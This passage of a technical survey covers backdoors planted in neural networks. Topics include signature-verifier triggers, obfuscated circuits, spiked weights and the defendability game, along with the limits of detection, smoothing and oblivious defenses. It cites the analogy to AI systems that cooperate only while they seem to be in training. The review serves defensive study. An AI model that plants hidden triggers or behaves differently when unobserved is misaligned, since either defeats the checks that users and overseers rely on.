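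The organizers have to build this network directly, because ordinary training could not learn the rule from labeled examples, just as Kaneko's models could not learn the hard lattice rule. The next section discusses the proof that no efficient detector can defend general circuits, which also uses punctured functions.

### Interpretability tools on a lightly scrambled model

Some companies protect users' prompts with much lighter forms of scrambling, such as shuffling a model's internal numbers into a secret order. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) tested whether standard tools for tracing a model's internal workings still work after this kind of change. They trained a version of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on text in which a secret shuffle had replaced each token's ID number with another.

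The researchers then compared the model with the standard GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". With one tool, they measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, contributes to the right answer. In both models, heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 helped most, while head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 hurt most.

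Another tool, activation patching, copies internal values from a run on one sentence into a run on an altered sentence to see which values restore the right answer. It traced the same route through both models, from the second mention of a name to the end of the sentence. The standard model had largely finished this processing by layer 8, while the scrambled model spread it out more and continued through layers 9 to 11.

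These results show at most a mild disruption of interpretability, not the serious one the paper's abstract describes, and the scrambling may not have caused it. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so a model that starts from random weights learns equally well under any numbering. The two models also learned from different collections of text, which could explain the difference by itself.

The matching heads are also surprising because the twelve heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a newly trained model would use the same numbered head for the same job only by chance. Even if the layers matched, the chance that all four heads would also match is about 1 in 9,500. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

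Stronger shuffles have not held up well either. Florencio and Barton cite an attack that recovers nearly all of users' prompts from shuffled internal values. A shuffle moves a model's parts around but keeps the connections among them, which an analyst can still trace. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that no trace of the original structure survives unless every equivalent network of similar size contains it.

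## When is an analyst guaranteed to catch a planted behavior?

The analysts in the earlier sections had to judge a finished network without knowing which inputs might trigger it. The bank has one advantage over them, because each time it uses the network it has a particular application to assess and only needs to know whether to trust that answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modeled this situation as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* and determined for which classes of functions an analyst can win. They were interested in it because of an analogy with AI systems that cooperate only while they appear to be in training, which the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes.

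### The game

In the game, the planter can only use functions from a class fixed in advance, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The planter, who knows the analyst's detection method, picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from the class.
2. A referee draws an input *x*\* at random from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The planter picks a second function *f*\* from the class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, and it may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
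4. The referee flips a coin. The analyst receives either *f* with a fresh random input, or *f*\* with *x*\*.
5. The analyst can read the function's full description and run it on further random inputs. They win by accepting the honest pair or rejecting the planted one.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every planter. In the bank example, the company first chooses an honest classifier. A random applicant then pays the company for a favor, and the company adds an exception for that applicant to the classifier. When the application arrives, the bank has to decide whether the classifier's answer comes from an exception.

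Flagging an input is never harder than flagging a network, because an analyst who could recognize planted networks could ignore the input. Flagging inputs is also often enough. For example, the bank can run the detector on every application and send the flagged ones to a loan officer.

### Why the planter cannot choose the trigger

A detection method that worked on nearly every input might still be useless if the planter could choose the trigger, because the planter would look for one of the rare inputs on which the method fails.

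It also matters that the planter chooses *f* before seeing *x*\*. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a class in which each function outputs 1 on a single *n*-bit string and 0 on all the others. If the planter saw *x*\* first, they could choose the *f* that outputs 1 on *x*\*, then remove that behavior by choosing an *f*\* that outputs 1 on some other random string instead. The rules allow this because the two functions disagree on only two of the 2^*n* strings. Whether the analyst receives *f* or *f*\*, they see a function with a random special string and an unrelated input on which the function outputs 0, so even an analyst with unlimited computing power can only guess which one they have.

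When *f* is chosen first and all strings are equally likely, its special string almost certainly differs from *x*\*. So *f* outputs 0 on *x*\*, and *f*\* must output 1 there. The analyst rejects whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and is almost always right.

The random trigger also limits what the theorems cover. A loan application with a valid signature in its last digits is not a random draw from the bank's applications, so the game does not cover the signature backdoor. It also does not cover a favored customer whom the company already had in mind when it chose the classifier.

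### The VC dimension

For an analyst with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

Rules of the form "approve if income is at least *t*" have VC dimension 1. For any one applicant, some of these rules approve and others refuse, but none approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Rules that compare a weighted sum of five fields with a threshold have VC dimension 6.

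Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts the analyst's best winning rate between 1 − 15 × VC × ε and 1 − ½(VC − 1)ε, though never below one half. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, this gives:

| Share of inputs the planter may change | Analyst's best winning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% to 50.5% |
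| 1 in 10,000 | 85% to 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% to 99.995% |

The upper limit comes from a strategy for the planter. The planter takes 100 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives 99 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The planter then labels the 99 by coin flips. If the trigger is one of the 99, the planter reverses only that label. Coin flips were equally likely to produce the old and new labels, so the analyst can't tell whether a label was reversed.

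Large networks have large VC dimensions, which makes the theorem's condition hard to meet. With a VC dimension of a billion, the theorem guarantees 99% confidence only if the planter changes fewer than one input in 1.5 trillion. Kaneko also uses VC dimension to bound the number of examples a defender needs, and notes that such a bound is loose for language models of current size.

### Learning and voting

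The analyst reaches the lower limit by using the suspect function only as a source of labeled examples. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the planter may change one input in 100,000.

1. The analyst draws 20,000 random inputs and labels them with the suspect function.
2. Using only those examples, the analyst predicts the label of the input in question. A method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 gets at most about 0.5% of such predictions wrong on random inputs.
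3. The analyst repeats both steps 2,000 times with fresh examples, and rejects if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's own answer.

If the function is *f*\*, a set of 20,000 examples has at least an 80% chance of missing every input that the planter changed. The set is then indistinguishable from one labeled by *f*, so it leads to a prediction of *f*(*x*\*), which is the opposite of *f*\*(*x*\*). Voting across predictions makes up for the sets that do include a changed input. It does not help if *x*\* is hard to predict, since the predictions may all be wrong together. Allowing for this, the analyst wins at least 98.5% of the time.

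A larger set of examples makes each prediction more accurate but is also more likely to include a changed input, so the best size is about 1/(5ε).

The detector works because a planted function has to be unusual for its class, agreeing with an ordinary function almost everywhere but making an exception that nothing else in its behavior would suggest. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give another method. The analyst draws one function at random, favoring those that closely agree with the suspect function, and checks whether the two functions give the same answer on the input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but they expect this method to be easier to approximate in practice, for example by slightly perturbing a network's weights, because it does not require relearning the function from scratch.

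### Analysts with limited time

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. For an efficient analyst, the natural replacement is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if one polynomial-time algorithm works for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. Given random labeled examples, the algorithm must output a rule whose error rate is below any chosen limit, and its probability of failing to do so must be below any other chosen limit.

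Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time detector reaches any desired confidence once ε is smaller than some inverse polynomial. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the analyst can run the learning algorithm in place of the slow prediction method and then vote as before. The analyst can reach 99% confidence with 922 votes if the learning algorithm's error and failure probability are each at most 1/1,200 and ε is small enough.

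Kaneko's defender learns the planter's rule from labeled triggers, whereas the analyst in this game has one input that may be a trigger and learns what the honest function would have output for it.

A class can also be defendable without being learnable. One example is a class of 2^*n* functions whose outputs are all independent coin flips. No efficient algorithm can learn one of these functions from examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the planter cannot find an *f*\* that differs from *f* only rarely, and the analyst wins with a detector that accepts every input. Christiano and colleagues then change the class so that the planter can always plant something, by adding one exception to each function and writing it openly in the function's description. The analyst can still always catch the planted behavior by checking whether the input is the exception.

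Their proof uses a random table that every program can consult. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table, which would let real computers run the example.

### Circuits cannot be defended

If one-way functions and an efficient obfuscator of the kind described in the previous section exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The planter needs that section's pseudorandom function *F*, its secret key *K*, and the reduced (punctured) key, which leaves out the label of *x*\*.

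The planter makes the honest function *f* by scrambling a circuit that labels each *n*-bit input *x* with *F*(*K*, *x*). After the referee draws *x*\*, the planter builds a second circuit that uses the punctured key to label every input except *x*\*, and stores the opposite of *F*(*K*, *x*\*) as the label for *x*\*. Scrambling this circuit gives *f*\*, which differs from *f* on one input out of 2^*n*.

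The proof uses an intermediate circuit to show that an efficient analyst can't tell the two cases apart. This circuit also uses the punctured key, but it stores the correct label for *x*\*. The proof then moves from the honest pair to the planted one in small steps.

1. The analyst receives *f* with a fresh random input. Replacing that input with *x*\* changes nothing, because *x*\* is also random and *f* does not depend on it.
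2. Replacing *f* with the scrambled intermediate circuit makes no visible difference. The two circuits give the same output on every input, and once idle gates make them the same size, obfuscation hides which one the planter started from.
3. Replacing the intermediate circuit with *f*\* changes only the stored label. An analyst who noticed could tell the right label of *x*\* from the wrong one using nothing but the punctured key, which the definition of a punctured function rules out.

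Therefore, no efficient analyst can win noticeably more than half the time, even when given the entire circuit and the triggering input. Unlike the trigger in the previous section, this one is an unaltered random input with no hidden seed.

With unlimited computing power, the learn-and-vote detector would lose at most about 4 games in 10^32, for 128-bit inputs and a VC dimension of one million. Anyone who knew *K* would not need that much power, because they could compare *F*(*K*, *x*\*) with the circuit's answer.

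The theorem assumes a planter who can choose the function directly. Kaneko points out that someone who can only poison training data never does this. The theorem also doesn't rule out defending smaller classes. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues asked whether polynomial-size circuits with only logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. If taking cube roots modulo a large composite number is hard, nobody can learn this class efficiently, so learning and voting would not settle the question. A positive answer would give the natural example they were looking for of a class that analysts can defend but not learn.

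### Checking the depth of a leaf

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a detector that does no learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that lies *k* different questions deep receives one input in 2^*k*. The detector follows the given input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

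Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the analyst wants 99% confidence. The detector then rejects any input that lands in a leaf reached by at most one input in 100,000, which means a leaf at least 17 questions deep.

In an honest tree, such leaves together receive at most 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1% of the inputs, so a random input causes a false alarm at most 1% of the time.

In the planted case, *f* and *f*\* disagree on *x*\*, so they also disagree on every input that shares a leaf with *x*\* in both trees. In *f*, the leaf of *x*\* almost always receives more than one input in 100,000. If its leaf in *f*\* did too, the two leaves would have more than one input in 10 billion in common. So if the planter may change fewer inputs than that, the exception must be in a deep leaf of *f*\*, where the detector finds it.

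The procedure takes about as long as running the tree once, while any learning algorithm needs many examples. The flagged path also shows the analyst which conditions lead to the answer. But the analyst needs the tree itself. A network fine-tuned to follow a tree, like those in *Pando*, has no visible path whose length an analyst could count.

### Mechanistic defenses

Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer on the given input, rather than the function's answers on other inputs. The depth check is mechanistic in this sense.

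One might hope to extend the idea to Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no inputs with AND and OR gates. The analyst could run the formula on the suspicious input, record the zeros and ones that arrive at each gate, and reject if some gate receives a combination that is very rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four inputs, and with *ab* as shorthand for "*a* AND *b*", the honest and planted formulas are:

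*f* = *x*₄*x*₃

*f*\* = ((*x*₁ OR *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ OR *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃

Multiplying out the second formula gives *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ OR *x*₄*x*₃, so the two formulas disagree only when the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0. The same pattern works for any number of inputs, and with 40 the formulas disagree on one input out of about a trillion.

On random inputs, every gate in the planted formula receives each combination of zeros and ones at least one time in eight. The formula carries a running value from left to right, and on the trigger each OR gate receives a running value of 1 on one side and a 0 on the other. Ordinary inputs often produce the same combination. The trigger is unusual because the running value is 1 although the last input is 0, but no single gate receives both of those values.

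The strangeness is easy to see in the multiplied-out version, which contains the term *x*₁*x*₂…*x*₃₉. That term equals 1 for only about one in 550 billion random inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defense might begin by rewriting the formula. But multiplying out can make a formula exponentially longer, so the analyst would need a better way to rewrite it, and Christiano and colleagues do not offer one.

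### Smoothing the input

An analyst who can't tell whether an input is a trigger may still be able to get a trustworthy answer to it by averaging the network's outputs over randomly perturbed copies of the input, which removes the effect of small triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave bounds for this in 2022.

Suppose the network outputs a number between −1 and +1, and the analyst adds Gaussian noise of size σ to each of the *d* numbers in the input, then averages the outputs over that noise. If an input moves by some distance, the averaged output changes by at most 3.84/σ times that distance. However, the averaging can increase the average error by up to 2*L*σ√*d*, where *L* is the most that the right answer changes when the input moves by a distance of 1.

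Two images of 784 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, are at most 28 apart, so if the right answer is −1 for some images and +1 for others, *L* is at least 2/28. The extra error allowed by the bound is then at least 4σ, and to keep it to 0.1 the analyst must choose σ no larger than 0.025. A σ of 0.025 protects against a trigger in the last binary digits of each pixel, like the one in the previous section, because such a trigger moves the image by less than 0.0006 and so changes the averaged output by less than 0.09. But turning one pixel from black to white moves the image by 1, and at that distance the bound no longer excludes any change.

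Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a more favorable case, in which *L* is at most 1/*d*^(3/4). If the network takes 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 as input, the right answer would then vary by at most 0.1 across all possible inputs, leaving little difference for a classifier to detect.

These are worst-case limits, and the real loss of accuracy may be much smaller. The guarantee against small triggers needs no assumption about the data, so an analyst can apply the noise first and then measure the loss. But averaging is slow. Their bound requires 100,000 runs of the network to estimate one averaged output to within 0.01 about 98.7% of the time.

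The planter can also avoid the problem by planting the behavior on a whole region. If the company's network approves every application that resembles a favored customer's, noise only produces more applications that the network approves. The region can be so small that the bank's accuracy tests never include an application from it.

### Asking about other inputs

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) get around this by never running the network on or near the suspicious input. Their method builds on a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs.

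Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 58 safely, we draw a random number, say 40. We use the program to compute 27 + 40, which is 67, then 58 − 40, which is 18, and finally 67 + 18, which is 85. Each input is random, so each answer is wrong at most 15% of the time and the final result is right at least 55% of the time. If we repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, the chance of error shrinks exponentially, even though we never learn which inputs the program gets wrong.

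A planter is in the same position as the faulty program. They can corrupt the network's answers on any inputs they choose, but only on a small fraction of inputs, because the bank can check the network's accuracy with a modest number of labeled examples.

The researchers require the analyst's corrected answers to be accurate and to follow nearly the same distribution whichever accurate network the planter supplied, a property they call canonicalization. The answers need not exactly match those an honest network would have given. Because the planter's choices have almost no effect on the result, a client who would trust a network from that fixed distribution can trust the corrected answers too. The method must also use fewer resources than training a new network, since otherwise the client could discard the suspect network and train a replacement.

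All of this depends on the right answers having some known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for every data distribution. They give constructions for a few kinds of distribution, all with inputs spread evenly over their range.

### Which functions the method covers

One construction produces an entire clean function for rules on *n* yes-or-no inputs that are close to a combination of a few parities, each with a weight of at least τ. A parity records whether the number of "yes" answers in a fixed set of inputs is odd or even. Decision trees of depth log *n* qualify, with τ = 2/*n*.

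The analyst queries the suspect network with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds every parity that correlates noticeably with a function's answers. If the network is accurate enough, each parity in the true rule has at least half the rule's minimum weight in the network, whatever the planter has done, so the algorithm finds them all. The analyst then discards the network and uses new labeled examples to re-estimate the weights of the parities it found. Because the weights come from the new data, the planter has almost no influence on the final function.

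For trees of depth log *n*, this takes polynomial time, whereas the standard way to learn such a tree from random examples takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 10^30 steps. But the network's error rate has to be very low, on the order of 1/*n*², which is about one in a million with 1,024 inputs.

Another construction applies when the correct answers are close to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. It corrects one answer at a time and needs no labeled examples.

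1. The analyst draws a random point from the range of inputs.
2. They draw a second point on the line that runs from the suspicious input through the first point, in such a way that the second point, taken by itself, is also evenly distributed over the range.
3. They run the network on both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to the suspicious input.
4. They repeat this and take the median.

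Each point is an ordinary random input, so the planter can't have corrupted many of them. The number of runs does not grow with the number of input variables, *n*, while learning a weighted sum from scratch takes at least on the order of *n* examples.

The method magnifies small errors. In a ball of 100 dimensions, half of all points lie in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. If the suspicious input is at the center, both random points are near the surface and typically only about 1% of the radius apart. Extending a line from them to the center multiplies their errors by about 100. The theorem allows for a factor of 20*n*, so with *n* = 100, the network has to be within 0.00005 of the truth on most inputs to correct answers to within 0.1.

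Within that margin of 0.1, the planter still controls where the answer falls. If the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious, an improved version removes this control on average. The analyst compares the network's outputs with some new labeled examples, estimates the constant shift the planter introduced, and subtracts it.

The last construction handles polynomials of degree *k* by using *k* + 1 points on the line instead of two. It can multiply errors by a factor on the order of (*nk*²)^*k*. With 100 inputs and degree 3, that factor is about 700 million, so it seems very unlikely that a trained network would be precise enough to benefit. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

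### Correct answers without the rule

The 2024 papers divide the powers between planter and analyst differently.

| | Defendability game | Oblivious defense |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution and the right answers | The planter | Nature |
| Who chooses the input in question | Chance | The planter |
| What the analyst can use | The function's full description and its answers on random inputs | The network's answers and, in some constructions, new labeled examples |
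| What the analyst must produce | A verdict on the input | An accurate answer that hardly depends on the planter |

Either result would satisfy a bank that only wants sound loan decisions, but both may be of little help in a blinded extraction challenge. Suppose a challenge network's honest rule is a shallow decision tree, and an analyst uses the parity construction to produce a clean function. This function accurately describes the honest rule but omits the planted one. It predicts the planted network's answers well on ordinary inputs but fails on triggered ones, as would a description written by an analyst who never noticed the signature verifier.

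The analyst could still run both functions on a given input and check whether they disagree. A disagreement might come from a trigger or from one of the network's ordinary mistakes. To catch a planted behavior this way, the analyst would also need to start with a triggered input.

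## Do the proofs cover deep networks trained in the usual way?

Companies that build classifiers today normally train every layer of a deep network, often starting from one that someone else trained. But the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues need a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged. Obfuscation can hide a planted behavior in any network, though only if honest companies obfuscate theirs too.

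The 2022 proofs need the random layer because they replace it with the lists from the hard problem. Nobody knows how to do this with a trained layer, because a proof that two distributions are indistinguishable needs a description of both, and nobody can describe the distribution of weights that training produces. Training correlates the weights with one another and makes them depend on the data, the random starting point and the order of the examples.

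### Black-box access avoids the problem

The signature backdoor does not have this problem, because the planter only has to match the original network's answers, and the weights can look different. In 2025, Ngo and colleagues used it on standard image classifiers by adding the verifier alongside a trained network, which they left unchanged.

They tested the attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was 92.26% accurate. Accuracy was 92.29% when the images carried a message and signature in the wrong place, and fell to 0.80% when they were in the right place. This is below the 10% expected from guessing because the hidden message includes the image's correct label, which the verifier uses to pick a wrong one. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%.

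The signature has to fit in the image. An ordinary 512-bit signature fits easily among the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image. A signature designed to withstand quantum computers takes about 19,000 bits, so the researchers could test it only on ImageNet, which has larger images.

Reading and checking the longer signature also took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 took to classify the image. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the network's answers, not how long they take, so a customer could notice the delay without contradicting the theorem. The delay is harder to notice in larger networks, which already take longer to run, and Ngo and colleagues expect faster decoding to shorten it. They leave white-box undetectability to future work.

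### A reference made by adding noise

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues claimed the first attack on practical architectures that no efficient analyst can detect, even by reading the weights. They could not describe the honest distribution, so they chose a clean reference they could describe, which is a normally trained network with independent Gaussian noise added to some weights in its last layers. The planted network has the same kind of noise plus a sparse spike like the one in the 2022 ReLU construction.

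The proof is again a reduction to sparse PCA. Subtracting the original trained weights and dividing by the size of the noise leaves ordinary Gaussian lists in the reference network and spiked lists in the planted one. Conversely, anyone who wants to know whether some lists contain a spike can scale them, add them to the trained weights, and run the detector on the resulting network. The detector has the same advantage on the networks as on the lists, and the sparse PCA assumption limits that advantage to o(1).

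If the planter changes several layers, the proof replaces them one at a time. This step is less convincing because the direction of the spike in one layer depends on the random numbers in the previous layer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient analyst could recover this connection, but an analyst might still detect that two layers are connected without working out how.

The researchers also have to show that the noised network is clean. They define a clean classifier by its behavior, so any network that gives every input the same label as a clean network is also clean. They assume that the original network scores its top answer above the others by a clear margin on almost all ordinary inputs, and that the noise is too small to close that margin, so the noise does not change the answers on those inputs.

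The paper sometimes describes this as agreement on every input, which the proof does not establish. The margin assumption does not cover triggered inputs, which are not ordinary ones. In the experiments, the noised networks agreed with the originals on between 97.17% and 99.97% of inputs. The trigger also worked at nearly the same low or moderate rate on the noised and original networks, which is some evidence that the noise alone does not plant a hidden behavior.

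### Is a noised network an honest one?

Eggen and colleagues object that the reference is not the original network, and that its weights no longer come from a naturally occurring distribution.

Choudhary and colleagues defend the choice. A sound detector must give the same verdict on two networks that agree on every input, so if it accepts the original network, it must also accept the noised one. If no efficient detector can tell the planted network from the noised one, then every efficient detector either misses the planted behavior or rejects clean networks. The argument works like a counterexample in mathematics, which refutes a general claim even if nobody would come across it by accident.

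This defense is correct, but it shows only that no efficient detector is right about every possible network. The bank needs a detector that is right about the networks that companies deliver. It could reject any classifier whose last layers look as if someone had added noise to them. This would reject some harmless networks, but an honest contractor has little reason to produce those. The theorem does not rule out this policy, because it compares planted networks with noised ones, not noised networks with ordinary ones. The noise may well be hard to see among trained weights, but that remains unproved.

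As with obfuscation, organizers of a blinded extraction challenge could make the theorem apply by adding noise to every network.

Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof depends on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother ones. This objection is weaker, because the ReLU assumption matters mainly for showing that a trigger's signal travels from one modified layer to the next. The argument for hiding the spike does not use it. In two of the three architectures that Choudhary and colleagues tested, only the last layer is modified, so the signal does not have to reach another modified layer.

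### Nine tests outside the theorem's range

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They used images from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and GTSRB (traffic signs). Each cell gives the share of triggered images that the planted network assigned to the planter's chosen category, followed by the accuracy it lost on ordinary images.

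| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5%, lost 6.1 points | 93.5%, lost 8.5 points | 99.6%, lost 0.2 points |
| SVHN | 75.5%, lost 5.9 points | 80.4%, lost 9.1 points | 95.5%, lost 1.4 points |
| GTSRB | 75.0%, lost 7.9 points | 60.8%, lost 7.0 points | 70.8%, lost 0.4 points |

The researchers then ran three existing detectors on ten planted and ten noised networks for each of the nine pairs. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an input that produces each category, and flags the network if one category needs an unusually small change. It flagged 30 of the 90 planted networks and 31 of the 90 noised ones. FeatureRE, which searches the network's internal values, flagged nearly every small convolutional network and none of the others, for a total of 29 planted and 28 noised. UNICORN, which searches both inputs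 and internal values, flagged 28 planted networks and 15 noised ones, so it may have detected a difference between the two groups.

The mean advantage across all tests was 0.12. Some of that is chance, because with ten networks on each side the two rates rarely match exactly, and the average counts every difference as positive.

A much simpler test, flagging every network with accuracy below 85%, would have done better on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks. The noised networks averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the planted ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an analyst using this test catches about 94% of the planted networks and flags almost none of the noised ones, for an advantage of about 0.94. The theorem is supposed to cover this analyst, who is efficient and has access to the data. The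 test would work less well on the Vision Transformers, which lost little accuracy.

The theorem and the experiment can disagree because the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. Sparse PCA is hard only if θ, the extra variance of the spike relative to the noise, is far below *k*√(log *d* / *t*), where *t* is now the number of modified units in the layer. In the tests, θ was at least about 100 times that threshold, ignoring constants.

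Choudhary and colleagues say their values are compatible with the theorem, because its condition concerns only how fast θ grows as layers get wider, and the ratio of θ to *k* did not rise with width across their three architectures. But if the ratio stayed at the lowest value in their tests, θ would fall below the threshold only in a layer where the number of inputs had more than 35,000 digits.

An analyst who had the original ResNet-18 could detect the spike without any search by subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones, squaring the differences and adding them up. By the researchers' figures, the total would average 19 to 51 times what the noise alone produces.

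The low advantage of 0.12 therefore shows only how three detectors performed and does not support the theorem. The theorem may still hold for a much weaker spike, but Choudhary and colleagues did not test whether a trigger works at that strength.

Their tests of neutralization had mixed results. Further training of the last layers on a few hundred clean images cut the trigger's success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, but the rate stayed above 99% for the small convolutional network and the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy recovered quickly in both cases, with ResNet-18 rising from 85.2% to 92.9% on SVHN after one pass through the images. A bank that retrains a network before checking its accuracy could therefore erase the best warning sign, the lower accuracy, while leaving the planted behavior in place.

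The construction applies to classifiers that end in fully connected layers, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text or speech.

### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues, also in May 2026, used a direction the network already has instead of adding a random one. A network that can tell deer from horses must represent the two differently, so its internal values contain a direction that leads from "deer" to "horse". The researchers strengthened such a direction in the weights just before the output. A trigger that pushes a deer image along that direction then makes the network label it a horse.

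They planted this behavior in ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). Each of the 16 tests used one source category and one target category. On average, the trigger made the networks classify 93% of the source images as the target category.

The same triggered images fooled the clean network 53% of the time on average. In one test on blood cells, the rate rose from 0% on the clean Vision Transformer to 89% on the planted one, but for automobiles and trucks it rose only from 91% to 95%. The researchers optimized each trigger against the planted network, so an outsider who optimized one against the clean network would probably do better than 53%. The experiments therefore do not measure backdoor strength in the sense of Bogdanov and colleagues.

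Planting the behavior reduced accuracy only slightly in most of the Vision Transformers, but ResNet18 lost up to 9 points on the tissue images. An accuracy test could reveal the planted behavior here too when the loss is that large.

### A conjecture about an unknown distribution

Eggen and colleagues do not prove that their planted behavior is undetectable. They treat detection as a hypothesis test in which the analyst sees one set of weights and has to decide whether it came from the distribution that ordinary training produces or from a version of that distribution with a spike. Neither distribution is known, and they conjecture that for some spikes no practical test succeeds often enough to be useful.

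Eggen and colleagues argue that an analyst cannot tell a learned feature from a planted one by its size. For a matrix of pure noise, random matrix theory gives an upper limit on how much the variance in any direction can exceed the average. A strong planted spike exceeds that limit, but so do some directions in trained matrices, because training builds useful features there. Eggen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such structure.

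The conjecture is weaker than the 2022 definition in one important respect. Under the 2022 definition, the honest training procedure is efficient and public, so an analyst can train as many clean networks as polynomial time allows and compare the suspect network with them. Eggen and colleagues assume an analyst who lacks the computing power, expertise or data to do this. Their assumption may be reasonable for a customer who pays someone else to train a very large model. It is much less plausible for the networks in the experiments, which the researchers made by training a public network for five more passes over a modest data set.

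The planter's secret is also easier to guess than in the earlier constructions, because the direction comes from the boundary between two categories instead of being drawn at random, as it was in 2022. Ten categories give only 45 pairs, and an analyst with labeled images can estimate the direction for each. Eggen and colleagues accept that the analyst may know the direction and the strength of the spike. The planted behavior is hidden only if clean networks look much like the planted one along those directions, which an analyst could check by training some clean networks.

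Eggen and colleagues say that a proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, which is an open problem.

### What five defenses tested

The researchers tried five defenses. Three are meant to neutralize the planted behavior. Fine-pruning deletes weights that the network hardly uses on ordinary inputs, then continues training. Clipping caps the largest weights, and noise injection adds random numbers to the weights. The other two, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, are meant to reconstruct a trigger.

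Eggen and colleagues report that no defense neutralized the attack without making the network unusable, but their results include exceptions. In one test on blood cells with ResNet18, the trigger succeeded on 90% of images before any defense. Clipping reduced this to 54%, and noise injection to 55%. The clean network sent 49% of the same triggered images to the target category, so these defenses removed most of the attack's effect. The network remained 96% accurate after clipping and 94% after noise injection, compared with 97% before. In most of the other tests, the trigger kept most of its success despite general-purpose defenses.

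Neural Cleanse failed in all 16 tests, where success meant naming the right target category in at least five of ten runs. This count covers only planted networks, so it does not measure the method's advantage, which is how much more often it flags planted networks than clean ones.

More importantly, all five defenses are general tools, and none of them examines the weights along the directions that separate categories, which is where an analyst who has read the paper would start. The tests show that a customer who relies on standard tools would probably miss the planted behavior. Cryptographic undetectability also requires that an analyst who knows the method would miss it, and the tests are not evidence of that.

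### The constructions compared

Each entry under "clean reference" is the honest network with which the result compares the planted one.

| Construction | Networks covered | Analyst's access | Assumption for hiding | Clean reference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier by Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist | The same classifier without the verifier | Proved |
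| Signature verifier for images by Ngo and colleagues | Any image classifier with room for a signature in its inputs | Black-box, without timing | Signatures are unforgeable | The untouched network | Follows from the 2022 proof |
| Pancake weights by Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random cosine features | White-box | CLWE is hard | Gaussian hidden weights | Proved |
| Spiked ReLU weights by Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard | Gaussian hidden weights | Proof sketched, advantage o(1) |
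| Obfuscated circuit (2024) | Any depth and training method | White-box | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Honest networks that the developer has also obfuscated | Proved |
| Compressing matrix by Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, whole-number inputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances | White-box, unlimited computing power | None | Honest networks of the same form | Proved, advantage o(1) |
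| Noise and a spike by Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard | The trained network with added noise | Proved for one layer against this reference, advantage o(1); tests outside the proof's range |
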